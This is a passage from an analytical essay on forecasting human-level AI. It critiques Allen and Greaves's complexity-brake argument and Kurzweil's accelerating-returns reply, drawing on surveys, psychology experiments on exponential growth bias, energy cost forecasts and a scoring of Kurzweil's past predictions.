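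For the fourth step, Allen and Greaves used a comparison with birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts work together.

Their evidence for the fifth step was that AI systems were brittle. A program that played excellent chess couldn't use its skill in other games, and the best medical diagnosis programs couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance. In a forum reply collected in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter drew the opposite lesson, writing that strong AI would probably not be far off by the time an AI could make that inference. Language models have been able to make it for years. The sceptics and the commenter had both used the inference to judge how close AI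 was, but it turned out to be one of the easier things on the way.

Later progress most clearly contradicts Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody can create the software "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". That claim makes the third route depend on the first. But developers built language models without a scientific theory of human cognition, by training large networks on text and keeping what worked. They still can't fully explain how their models reach an answer. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that mostly sided with Allen, argued that AI researchers were unlikely to succeed because neuroscientists barely understood the brain and AI researchers understood it far less. Most of what AI researchers have built since did not require that understanding.

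*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) had made this objection within days of the essay. Cannon was right that people can build things they don't understand, but it is easier to see that a difficulty might be avoidable than to see how people will avoid it. He was thinking of scanning and simulating systems such as the brain, and today's AI was developed in a different way.

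Several steps in the argument still hold. Neuroscientists do not yet understand the brain in detail, and those surveyed in 2025 gave even odds of copying a human brain by around 2125. Better software does matter, although training has blurred the line between software and hardware by using computing power to produce the software. The conclusion could also be true, because today's methods might stall short of human-level AI. But anyone who expects that now has to argue from the limits of those methods rather than from how little we understand the brain.

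Even where the complexity brake operates, a date can't be inferred from it alone. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the last, and the next one will take two years. If the work that researchers do each year also doubles every two years, each advance takes two years and ten take twenty. If the yearly work stops growing, the waits are 2, 4, 8 years and so on, and ten advances take 2,046 years. Allen and Greaves described how fast the problems get harder but not how fast the effort grows, so their brake is compatible with either answer.

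### Effort, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

The contrast Armstrong and colleagues draw between grind and insight is a matter of degree. Their extreme case of grind is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It depends on so many engineers in so many fields that their separate successes and failures average out into a predictable curve. They think most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind, and that people will manage the rest once computers are fast enough. They find this assumption well supported in only a few cases, such as whole brain emulation. They say forecasts of AI's date need much larger error bars if AI is instead as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, or as several open mathematical problems together.

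A sceptic who says that human-level AI needs a breakthrough has given a reason to be unsure of the date, which isn't the same as a reason to expect a late one. Allen and Greaves infer a late date from this uncertainty. *Existential risk from AI*, a collection of arguments on the subject, quotes their remark that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". If so, a breakthrough could also come earlier than predicted.

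The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of this. When Armstrong and colleagues chose it as their example in 2014, it had been open for 155 years. A forecaster who knew nothing else could have used a simple rule, which assumes that 2014 was equally likely to fall at any point in the problem's unsolved lifetime. The probability of a solution within the next *t* years is then *t* / (155 + *t*), or about 7% for twelve years. That forecast was sensible even though the problem was solved within those twelve years, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen. But the rule uses only the age of the problem, so it would have given nearly the same answer in 2024, when the tools for solving it were improving quickly.

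MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude. He began in a simpler setting, then steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, so the proof needed insight and some of it came from a machine. It also took a huge amount of effort. Williams thinks its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

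The result greatly weakens the sceptical argument that AI is only good for laborious work, and that progress on problems that need new ideas will therefore be no faster than human inspiration allows. When a machine can try and check many ideas with few resources, effort replaces some of the insight that used to be needed. If the same thing happens in AI research, breakthroughs there could come faster than the past record suggests.

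The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence that this will happen, or when, because it is one problem and an expert steered the work. Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check a finished proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that people would still have to confirm that the theorem in the code really was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had done that by the next day. But a proof that a computer has checked may still be hard for people to understand. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

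### What today's sceptics say is missing

Some sceptics still infer a distant date directly from the difficulty of the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in an older essay that human-level AI is probably just really hard and will take "a hundred years, or more, of concerted effort". He compared it to chemistry, which people have tried to understand for thousands of years and are still learning about. But chemists could make dyes, fertilisers and drugs while much of chemistry was still undiscovered, so knowing that a field is unfinished does little to help predict when it will reach a particular goal.

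A better version names an ability that current methods lack and explains why scaling them up won't supply it. Many researchers believe something like this. In a survey for the AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, run by the main American scientific society for AI, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The respondents were judging a method, though people often quote the result as a timeline. Someone could agree with the 76% and also expect the missing ideas within five years. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at everything by 2047, which is consistent with believing that scaling alone won't be enough. "Current approaches" also meant those of early 2025, and developers have kept changing them.

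Sceptics mention learning more than any other gap. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. A person gets better at a new job with practice, while a model that has finished training mostly has to rely on notes. The following month Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the same podcaster that AI agents would need about a decade before they could work like employees, partly because they couldn't keep learning. He thought the problems were solvable but hard, and was unusually candid in saying that a decade was what it felt like to him. Both statements are more than a year old and the field changes quickly, so a forecaster should check them against current systems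 before relying on them.

The objection about reliability rests on simple mathematics. If a job has *n* steps, and a system gets each one right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it finishes the job without error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models were doomed for this reason, since they produce text one piece at a time and can go wrong at each one.

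The Riemann proof shows that the calculation leaves out error correction. A system that got 99.9999% of lines right and never corrected any would produce 17 million faultless lines about once in 24 million attempts. Claude and Alpöge didn't need that kind of luck, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can try again. Errors compound as LeCun calculated only when no outside check catches them, and even then a model that notices some of its own mistakes will do better than his formula implies.

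The remaining objection, about open-ended work, is the strongest as of December 2026. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can score the answer, such as proofs and programs that have to pass tests. Scoring is slow, expensive or disputed when the task is to choose a research question, run a team or explain a proof so that people understand it. On this view, the successes in mathematics are what we should expect from systems that excel where a computer can check the answer, and they are weaker evidence of ability at other tasks. An optimist can reply that people also learn open-ended work from slow and disputed feedback, and that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over.

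This objection avoids Allen and Greaves's mistake. A machine can match people without anyone understanding the brain, but it can't match them across most intellectual tasks if it is bad at open-ended ones, because so much intellectual work is open-ended. In the calculation at the start of this section, the chance that human-level AI requires a solution therefore rises from 50% to nearly 100%, and the chance that the difficulty delays human-level AI until 2040 rises from 27% to about 54%. The 60% chance that nobody solves it by then is still a guess. To improve on that guess, a sceptic would need to measure how quickly models are getting better at work that no computer can score, which is hard for the same reason that training them on that work is hard.

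## Kurzweil's reply that experts extrapolate in straight lines

A sceptic who can't measure how quickly AI is improving still has to assume some pace, and Kurzweil thinks sceptics nearly always assume one that is too slow. He can therefore agree with them about how hard the problems are. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that this was a reasonable estimate at today's rate of progress. But the rate doubles every decade, he said, so the work would take only 25 years.

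### Immersion, straight lines and better tools

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil makes three separate complaints about forecasters. He says scientists and engineers are so immersed in the details of a current problem that they lose sight of where their field is going, and that they forget how much more powerful their tools will become. He calls these two errors "scientist's pessimism." The third error, which he thinks almost everyone makes, is to assume that progress will continue at its present rate. He calls this the "intuitive linear view."

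If immersion causes the doubt, people close to the research should doubt more than people further away, but in collected predictions AGI researchers expected human-level AI soonest and people outside AI expected it latest, although selection may account for that. If straight-line thinking causes the doubt, specialists are no worse than anyone else, and a forecaster gains nothing by turning to outsiders who think the same way. Overlooking future tools is a narrower fault and easier to check, because a forecaster can ask doubters what tools they expect to have in ten years.

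Kurzweil says experts extrapolate in straight lines because any exponential curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. In his parable, lily pads cover less than 1% of a lake, and the owner, seeing no sign that they are spreading, goes on holiday. The pads double every few days, and after seven more doublings they cover the whole lake.

Kurzweil adds that scientists learn to speak cautiously and rarely speculate beyond the current generation of research. This caution affects what they say in public, which may be more pessimistic than what they think.

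The same chapter partly supports the sceptics. Kurzweil says that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and to underestimate what is possible in the long term. If so, specialists who know the details should be good critics of a three-year forecast. Dreyfus was a good critic of Simon's ten-year forecasts, though he was not a specialist. Kurzweil also warns against applying exponentials too eagerly, as investors did with internet shares between 1997 and 2000.

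### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the essay that Allen and Greaves cited, explains why Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to keep rising. He argues that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so the stages come faster and faster. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up growth further. He adds that any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over.

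He turns this into a small model of computing. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, since engineers design computers with the help of computers. Together these give

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*),

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at rate *g*, the equation becomes

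d*W*/d*t* = *kW*e^(*gt*), so *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip and simplifies to an exponential of *t*², whose growth rate rises in a straight line.) Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to data on 49 calculators and computers. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

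The model assumes that each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount of power. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would make the assumption false. Suppose knowledge, *W*, grows at a rate proportional to its square root instead of to *W* itself. With constant spending, *W* then grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. But if spending grows at rate *g*, *W* eventually grows exponentially at rate 2*g*, even with the brake. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long people will keep increasing the money and effort they put in, which the model takes as given.

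Kurzweil says the rate of progress in technology generally doubles about every ten years. As support, the book's notes cite how long a quarter of Americans took to adopt successive inventions, from 35 years for the telephone to seven for the World Wide Web. These figures measure how fast people buy things, and a forecaster should hesitate to use them to judge how fast researchers solve problems.

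### What a rising rate does to a date

Suppose progress now runs at one unit a year and the rate doubles every *T* years. After *t* years the rate is 2^(*t*/*T*), and the progress made by then adds up to (*T*/ln 2)(2^(*t*/*T*) − 1). Setting this equal to *N*, the number of years the work would take at today's rate, and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*T*/ln 2) · ln(1 + *N* · ln 2/*T*).

The table applies this to Kurzweil's century and to three distances from the surveys of researchers about past progress.

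| Work left, in years at today's rate | *T* = 10 | *T* = 20 | *T* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 (median machine learning researcher, 2016) | 18 | 23 | 29 |
| 100 (Kurzweil's century) | 30 | 43 | 63 |
| 247 (middle of Hanson's range for his own area) | 42 | 65 | 107 |
| 1,980 (Hanson's respondents who said 1%) | 71 | 122 | 242 |

The largest distance is 55 times the smallest, but if the rate doubles every ten years, the longest wait is only four times the shortest. Once the distance is long, doubling it adds only about one doubling time to the wait. Kurzweil can therefore accept a much larger distance to human-level AI and still expect it this century. His forecast leaves less room for a longer doubling time, *T*, because raising it from 10 to 50 years adds 65 years to the wait in Hanson's case.

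With *T* = 10, a century of progress takes about 30 years, but Kurzweil says 25. He also says that the acceleration is itself speeding up, so a shrinking doubling time might explain the gap. The doubling time would have to shrink by nearly 3% a year, from ten years in 2000 to about five in 2025. But if it kept shrinking at that rate, the twenty-first century would contain more than a hundred quadrillion years of progress, and Kurzweil's figure is about twenty thousand. If it shrank slowly enough to give twenty thousand, a century of progress would still take roughly 30 years. In his other worked example, the formula gives a shorter time than he does. He says the first twenty years' worth of progress after 2000 would take fourteen years, but the formula gives between twelve and thirteen.

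A simpler explanation for the 25 years is that he counted each decade as if the rate reached at its end had applied throughout. The first ten years then contribute 20 years of progress, the next ten contribute 40, and five more years at eight times today's rate contribute the last 40. Ten decades counted this way come to 20,460 years, which also matches his other figure. He doesn't show his working in the chapter, but this looks more like generous rounding than a hidden acceleration, and it moves the date by only five years.

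At Kurzweil's doubling rate, Hanson's 247 years shrink to about 42, which moves the date from 2259 to 2054, counting from 2012. Someone who accepts the doubling should also apply it to the past. If progress has been speeding up, most of the 7.5% that Hanson's area covered in twenty years came near the end, so today's rate is higher than the twenty-year average. Correcting for this cuts the remaining work to about 133 years at today's rate, and the wait to about 34 years. Hanson's pessimistic estimate of progress then gives a date of 2046.

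But if the rate had doubled every decade, the second of those two decades would have brought twice as much progress as the first. Hanson saw no noticeable acceleration in his own area, and only a few of his respondents reported any in theirs. The formula can correct a straight-line projection only if progress is really accelerating, and the researchers had been there to see whether it was.

### Kurzweil's answers to Allen

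Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns isn't a law of nature, so the trends behind it could stop. In his 2011 reply, Kurzweil compared technology to a gas, whose pressure and temperature physicists can predict very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that overall measures of technology, such as computing power per dollar, likewise follow smooth curves even though individual projects are unpredictable.

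The comparison works well when the projects are independent. If ten thousand projects each have the same random variation, their average varies only 1% as much as any one of them. But technology projects share funding, suppliers and ideas. If their results have a correlation of just 0.1, the average still varies about 32% as much as a single project, and adding more projects barely reduces that. Even so, the price of computing has fallen smoothly for a century, which supports Kurzweil. But that evidence covers only the price of computing, and human-level AI might depend on a few related projects whose luck doesn't average out.

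His other answer concerned software, which Allen and Greaves thought was improving too slowly. Kurzweil cited an example from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician who works on optimisation. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Over those fifteen years, the gain from hardware doubled every eighteen months, and the gain from algorithms doubled slightly more than once a year.

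Grötschel's example refutes the idea that software always lags behind hardware. But it is one striking case, and planning a factory's production is a precisely defined problem with a checkable answer, so mathematicians could tell at once whether a new method was faster. Nobody in 2011 could have said how many 43,000-fold improvements separated the programs of the day from human-level AI, or whether human-level AI required improvements of that kind.

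### Do people really think in straight lines?

Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, and Kurzweil is right on the narrow question. People who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition usually guess far too low, an error known as exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series. The answers fitted a simple model in which people expected growth by a constant factor, but one much smaller than the true factor. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 follow-up, the exponent people used was typically less than a fifth of the correct one. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone using a fifth of the correct exponent would expect it to grow only fourfold.

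Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, found that a polynomial described the answers in a later study better than a shrunken exponential did. Under either model, the estimates are much too low.

In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told 227 participants, nearly all university students from outside science and engineering, that a country had 974 cases of a disease. The experiment took place in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19 in Switzerland. One group learned that cases were growing by 26% a day and had to estimate the number after 30 days without a calculator. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the group guessed too low. A straight-line projection gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to that than to the correct number.

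The other group received the same information as a doubling time of three days. Their median answer was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. With slower growth, the change of wording removed the typical underestimate. The correct answer in that case was about 13,000. Students who were told that cases grew by 9% a day gave a median of 5,000, while those who were told that cases doubled every eight days gave a median of 15,000.

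Schonger and Sele then asked the students how they thought the others had done, and 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that most of the others had guessed too low. So being aware of the bias doesn't protect people from it.

People also misremember growth they have just lived through. In the same month, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. This supports Kurzweil's claim about intuition quite directly, because people who remember accelerating growth as steady have no acceleration to project forward.

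The error seems specific to curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. The participants extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias.

Some changes in presentation help people extrapolate exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a falling series instead of a rising one. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, reduced the error by giving people raw case numbers instead of a graph. The 1978 follow-up found that giving people more data points from the same series doesn't help.

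*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a systematic review, cites evidence that the bias persists even among people with an advanced mathematical education. But these experiments are a poor model of an AI researcher making a forecast. The participants answer by intuition, while the researcher can use a calculator and a logarithmic graph, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. The participants also know that growth is exponential, or can see it in the data, whereas it is disputed whether AI's abilities are growing exponentially.

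AI researchers also seem not to project in straight lines from their own view of past progress. As Grace noticed, the dates they give in surveys are far earlier than their estimates of past progress would imply at a constant pace. The comparison is rough, because different people answered the two questions. But the people who analysed Hanson's question drew the straight line to 247 years, and the researchers themselves seem to have expected faster progress.

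### Specialists and the price of solar power

Energy technology is a better test, because specialists have forecast its costs for years and the outcomes are public. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts with those of two simple models. In one model, costs fall exponentially with time, as in Moore's law. In the other, they follow Wright's law, falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers ran the models from various past years, using only data available at the time, and checked the experts' and models' forecasts against actual 2019 costs for six technologies.

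The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. Meng and colleagues also forecast costs in 2030, for which the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. That is worrying because the experts had the worse record. This comparison is the best evidence that Kurzweil's complaint applies to specialists, since someone who ignored the experts and extended an exponential would have done better.

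But the models' forecasts were also too pessimistic for almost every technology. The models already extrapolated exponentially, so the intuitive linear view can't explain their errors. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, adds a caution in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre: the study covered one period and a set of related technologies, so the six results are far from six independent tests.

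The most famous case of experts underestimating technological progress is solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of the energy system and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall and the actual rate to an 80% fall. Way and colleagues argue that such models have systematically overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated how quickly people would install it.

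Straight-line thinking, Kurzweil's explanation, accounts for only part of this error. A forecaster in 2010 who correctly foresaw the first year's gain in solar power per dollar, then assumed the same absolute gain every year, would have predicted a 64% fall in cost by 2020. The average projection was a 23% fall, so the modellers must have expected much slower progress from the start. If they had correctly foreseen the first year's fall in cost and assumed the same fall in dollars every year, they would have predicted a cost of zero within seven years.

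The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggests a more social explanation in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*. He says experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar has already had one. On this explanation, the problem is what experts are willing to say, as in Kurzweil's remark about scientists' cautious training. A forecaster could address this by asking experts privately or paying them for accuracy, without replacing their forecasts with an extrapolated trend.

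Specialists do revise their views after a surprise. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a second survey of wind specialists, taken after five years of falling costs. They now expected wind to become cheap enough to play a larger role than previously anticipated. Even so, their predicted fall of 37–49% by 2050 is only about 2% a year. This lag behind actual costs is widespread, since *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as too pessimistic in October 2025, especially for solar panels and batteries.

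Specialists can still help with forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which researchers ask specialists to rate things they can judge reliably, such as how complex a component's design is and how much customisation it needs. The researchers then use the records of other technologies to convert these ratings into a rate at which costs should fall. In a check against the actual costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which focuses sunlight with mirrors, the projected ranges overlapped the real ones by 83–100%. AI has no comparable record of finished technologies from which to estimate a pace, but forecasters can still separate what experts know about the technology from how fast they expect it to progress.

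### Where the reply falls short

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected in a magazine column that falling costs and faster chips don't by themselves make machines smarter. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that machines were already getting smarter, and described talking to a German speaker through a program that translated his speech as he spoke. Dertouzos replied that such systems imitated a tiny corner of human behaviour, and that nobody had any basis for saying whether machine intelligence would be achieved.

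Events since this exchange have favoured Kurzweil. Developers have turned computing power into ability on a large scale, and the tiny corner now includes proofs of famous theorems. But there is a more precise version of the objection. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds an equal step of ability. Exponential growth in computing power then produces linear growth in ability, and the intuitive linear view is correct about ability, which is what people care about. Hanson's figure of 247 years would then stand. To shorten it, Kurzweil has to show that ability itself is accelerating, which he can't do with a graph of computing power.

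He has a similar problem estimating how far there is to go. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, estimated that simulating the human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, a figure that covers only the hardware. In his 2001 essay he had argued that errors in such estimates hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. This is fair for hardware. If computing power doubles every year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand delays the forecast by ten years. But by his own figures, progress in general doubles every ten years, so the same error in estimating how much general progress is needed would delay the forecast by a century.

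For the software, Kurzweil argues that the brain's design can't be more complicated than the genome, which holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. This is a clever way to limit how complex the design could be, but it doesn't limit how long people will take to find it, and evolution needed billions of years.

Critics also point out that exponential growth always ends. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* gives transport as an example. The fastest military and passenger aircraft ever built are no longer in service, and the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976. Kurzweil accepts that every method follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but he says a new method takes over each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors. He also says, though his critics seldom mention it, that extending a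 trend is valid only if the methods needed to continue it are available and won't run out.

That condition is sensible but hard to check from the trend alone. In the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1% of its ceiling is only 1% below a pure exponential, and at 10% it is only 10% below. Ordinary noise in the data can hide gaps of that size, so the curve alone can't show whether the ceiling is near. Aircraft designers in the 1960s had seen speeds rise for decades, but speeds then levelled off. To judge whether AI will do the same, a forecaster has to look at what might limit it, such as money, electricity, chips and training data, and specialists know more about these limits than people who extend curves.

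Choosing the curve takes judgement too. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that several equally defensible models gave substantially different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. Trends can also stop for reasons outside technology. Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees steady progress with hiccups, while he himself sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" that human stupidity could undo.

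Aaronson admitted that his emotions and experiences coloured this view, and said the same of Kurzweil's. Both may be right about each other, but explaining why someone doubts a claim doesn't show that the claim is true. At most, it shows that they would have doubted the claim whether or not it was true, which brings the likelihood ratio of their doubt down to 1. In the earlier example, one expert's doubt raised the probability that AI was far off from 50% to 64%. If Kurzweil's diagnosis of that expert is fully correct, the forecaster goes back to 50%. To go below 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that AI is near, which an account of the expert's psychology can't provide.

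The diagnosis also applies equally to sceptics who are right and sceptics who are wrong, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Every specialist is immersed in something, and Kurzweil says almost everyone thinks in straight lines. Someone could have used his reply in 1965 to dismiss everyone who correctly doubted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and in 1976 to dismiss the engineers who correctly doubted that aircraft would keep getting faster.

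Kurzweil's reply is useful when a sceptic has set out their reasoning and it assumes a constant rate of progress. Hanson divided the remaining distance by the past rate and assumed that the rate would hold. Dropping that assumption changes his date by two centuries. The reply doesn't address a sceptic who says that models can't yet learn open-ended work because nobody can score it cheaply, since that argument doesn't extrapolate from a trend. To answer it, Kurzweil would have to name the tool that will do the scoring.

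## Kurzweil's own examples and predictions checked

Kurzweil illustrates the experts' mistake with four cases from the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*: the human genome, the Internet, obesity drugs and self-replicating nanotechnology. In each case, he contrasts someone's expectation of slow progress with the exponential view. He chose the cases himself, and when the book came out in 2005, he already knew how the first two had ended, so only the other two tested his foresight.

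### The genome

According to Kurzweil, biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could read the whole human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, so they expected the job to take a century or longer. But if the amount completed doubles every year, one ten-thousandth becomes the whole genome after about 13.3 doublings, which points to 2003 or 2004. The Human Genome Project announced that it had finished in April 2003, two years early. (It had read about 92% of the genome. Other researchers read most of the rest by 2022.)

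The story is weaker evidence for the exponential view than it looks, because the biochemists must also have expected sequencing to become enormously faster. At one ten-thousandth of the genome a year, the work would have taken 10,000 years, but they predicted a century. Kurzweil's own rule for technology in general, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, turns 10,000 years of work into 94. The biochemists' estimate therefore almost matched his general rule, and it was wrong because sequencing sped up far more quickly than technology in general.

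Kurzweil doesn't name the biochemists, and experts at the time were divided. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council, made up largely of leading biologists, recommended the Human Genome Project and thought about fifteen years was realistic, which proved accurate. It also advised spending the early years on maps and better sequencing methods, so its members expected their tools to improve. Prominent opponents, such as the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis, mostly objected that the project would take money from better research. Someone could make that objection and still accept the fifteen-year estimate.

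Kurzweil later told the story differently. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a Fortune profile (O'Keefe, 2007), quotes him saying that the project had done only 1% after seven years, when critics called it impossible, and that seven more doublings completed it. The two versions are consistent, because seven doublings of one ten-thousandth come to 1.3%. But actual progress was less smooth, with a burst that nobody could have predicted from a graph in 1990. The public project's draft went from about 10% of the genome to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, after its leaders had bought faster machines and a private company, Celera, had begun competing with it.

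### The Internet

Kurzweil says that people in the mid-1980s doubted the Internet would ever matter because it had only tens of thousands of nodes, and engineers could add only a few thousand a year. He says the number was doubling every year, so they should have expected tens of millions within ten years.

He is right about the growth but not about the starting point. Surveys of Internet hosts, or computers with their own network address, found 1,961 in October 1985. Annual doubling from there would have produced about 2 million by October 1995, but the surveys found 6.6 million by July of that year, so the number had doubled about every ten months. Kurzweil started roughly ten times too high and assumed slower growth than occurred, and the two errors partly cancel out. Someone in 1985 who projected annual doubling from the true count would have predicted too few hosts, but would have come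 much closer than someone who added a thousand hosts a year.

In 1985, choosing which curve to extend was harder than extending it. France's Minitel, a network of home terminals, was also growing fast and had hundreds of times as many terminals as the Internet had hosts, but it closed in 2012.

Kurzweil names no doubters here either, and some specialists were already backing the Internet. In 1985 the US National Science Foundation chose the Internet's protocols for a new network linking universities. The most famous expert failure came ten years later, when Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, predicted that the Internet would collapse in 1996. He publicly admitted his mistake in 1997. Metcalfe had considered exponential growth, and thought the network would fail because it was growing so fast.

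### Obesity drugs

At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking the gene for the insulin receptor in fat cells. He said drugs for people would be available in five to ten years, or by 2013.

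Watson and Kurzweil were talking about a drug that would let people overeat without gaining weight, and no such drug arrived by the date Kurzweil predicted. American regulators approved two weight-loss drugs in 2012, but both worked mainly by reducing appetite and had modest effects. The manufacturer of one, lorcaserin, withdrew it in 2020 because of a possible cancer risk. Much stronger drugs came later. Regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, after a trial in which people taking it lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, and tirzepatide in 2023. These drugs also make people less hungry, by imitating gut hormones. Kurzweil expected the drug to come from techniques such as RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, but drugs of that kind only reached early human trials for obesity around 2025.

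Who was closer depends on what counts as the drug. Semaglutide came 18 years after the conference, so if it counts, Kurzweil missed by eight years and Watson by 32. If only a drug that allows overeating counts, Kurzweil's date passed 13 years ago and Watson could still be right. I give Kurzweil some credit for expecting a breakthrough within decades rather than half a century, but he gave a date and a mechanism, and both were wrong. He also inferred the date from a result in mice, and most such results never lead to a human drug.

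### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In the remaining case, a Nobel laureate said at a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, and Kurzweil said 25. Counted from the book's publication, those estimates give about 2105 for the laureate and about 2030 for Kurzweil. Chemists have made small DNA structures that copy themselves when someone supplies ready-made parts, but nobody has built the kind of machine the panel was discussing.

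A related forecast in the same chapter can be checked sooner. Kurzweil expects that in the 2020s nanotechnology-based devices will make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. With three years of the decade left, nothing close to this exists. The laureate hasn't been proved right yet, but Kurzweil's date now looks very unlikely.

### Scoring the predictions

Four cases chosen to make a point can't show how often Kurzweil is right. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with a record of accurate prediction, citing his forecasts that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000 and that drones would be common in war by 2009. Both came true, and the chess forecast was far better than Simon's, but we can't know how much weight they deserve without counting his misses too.

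Kurzweil's predictions can be checked because his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists them separately for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 list into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order. Each volunteer judged at least ten, and one judged all 172, for a total of 531 assessments. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They were also told to consider whether it would have been useful to someone planning in 1999, rather than whether it sounded impressive afterwards.

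The volunteers called 27% of the statements true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and couldn't classify 11%. That makes 42% broadly right and 46% broadly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific.

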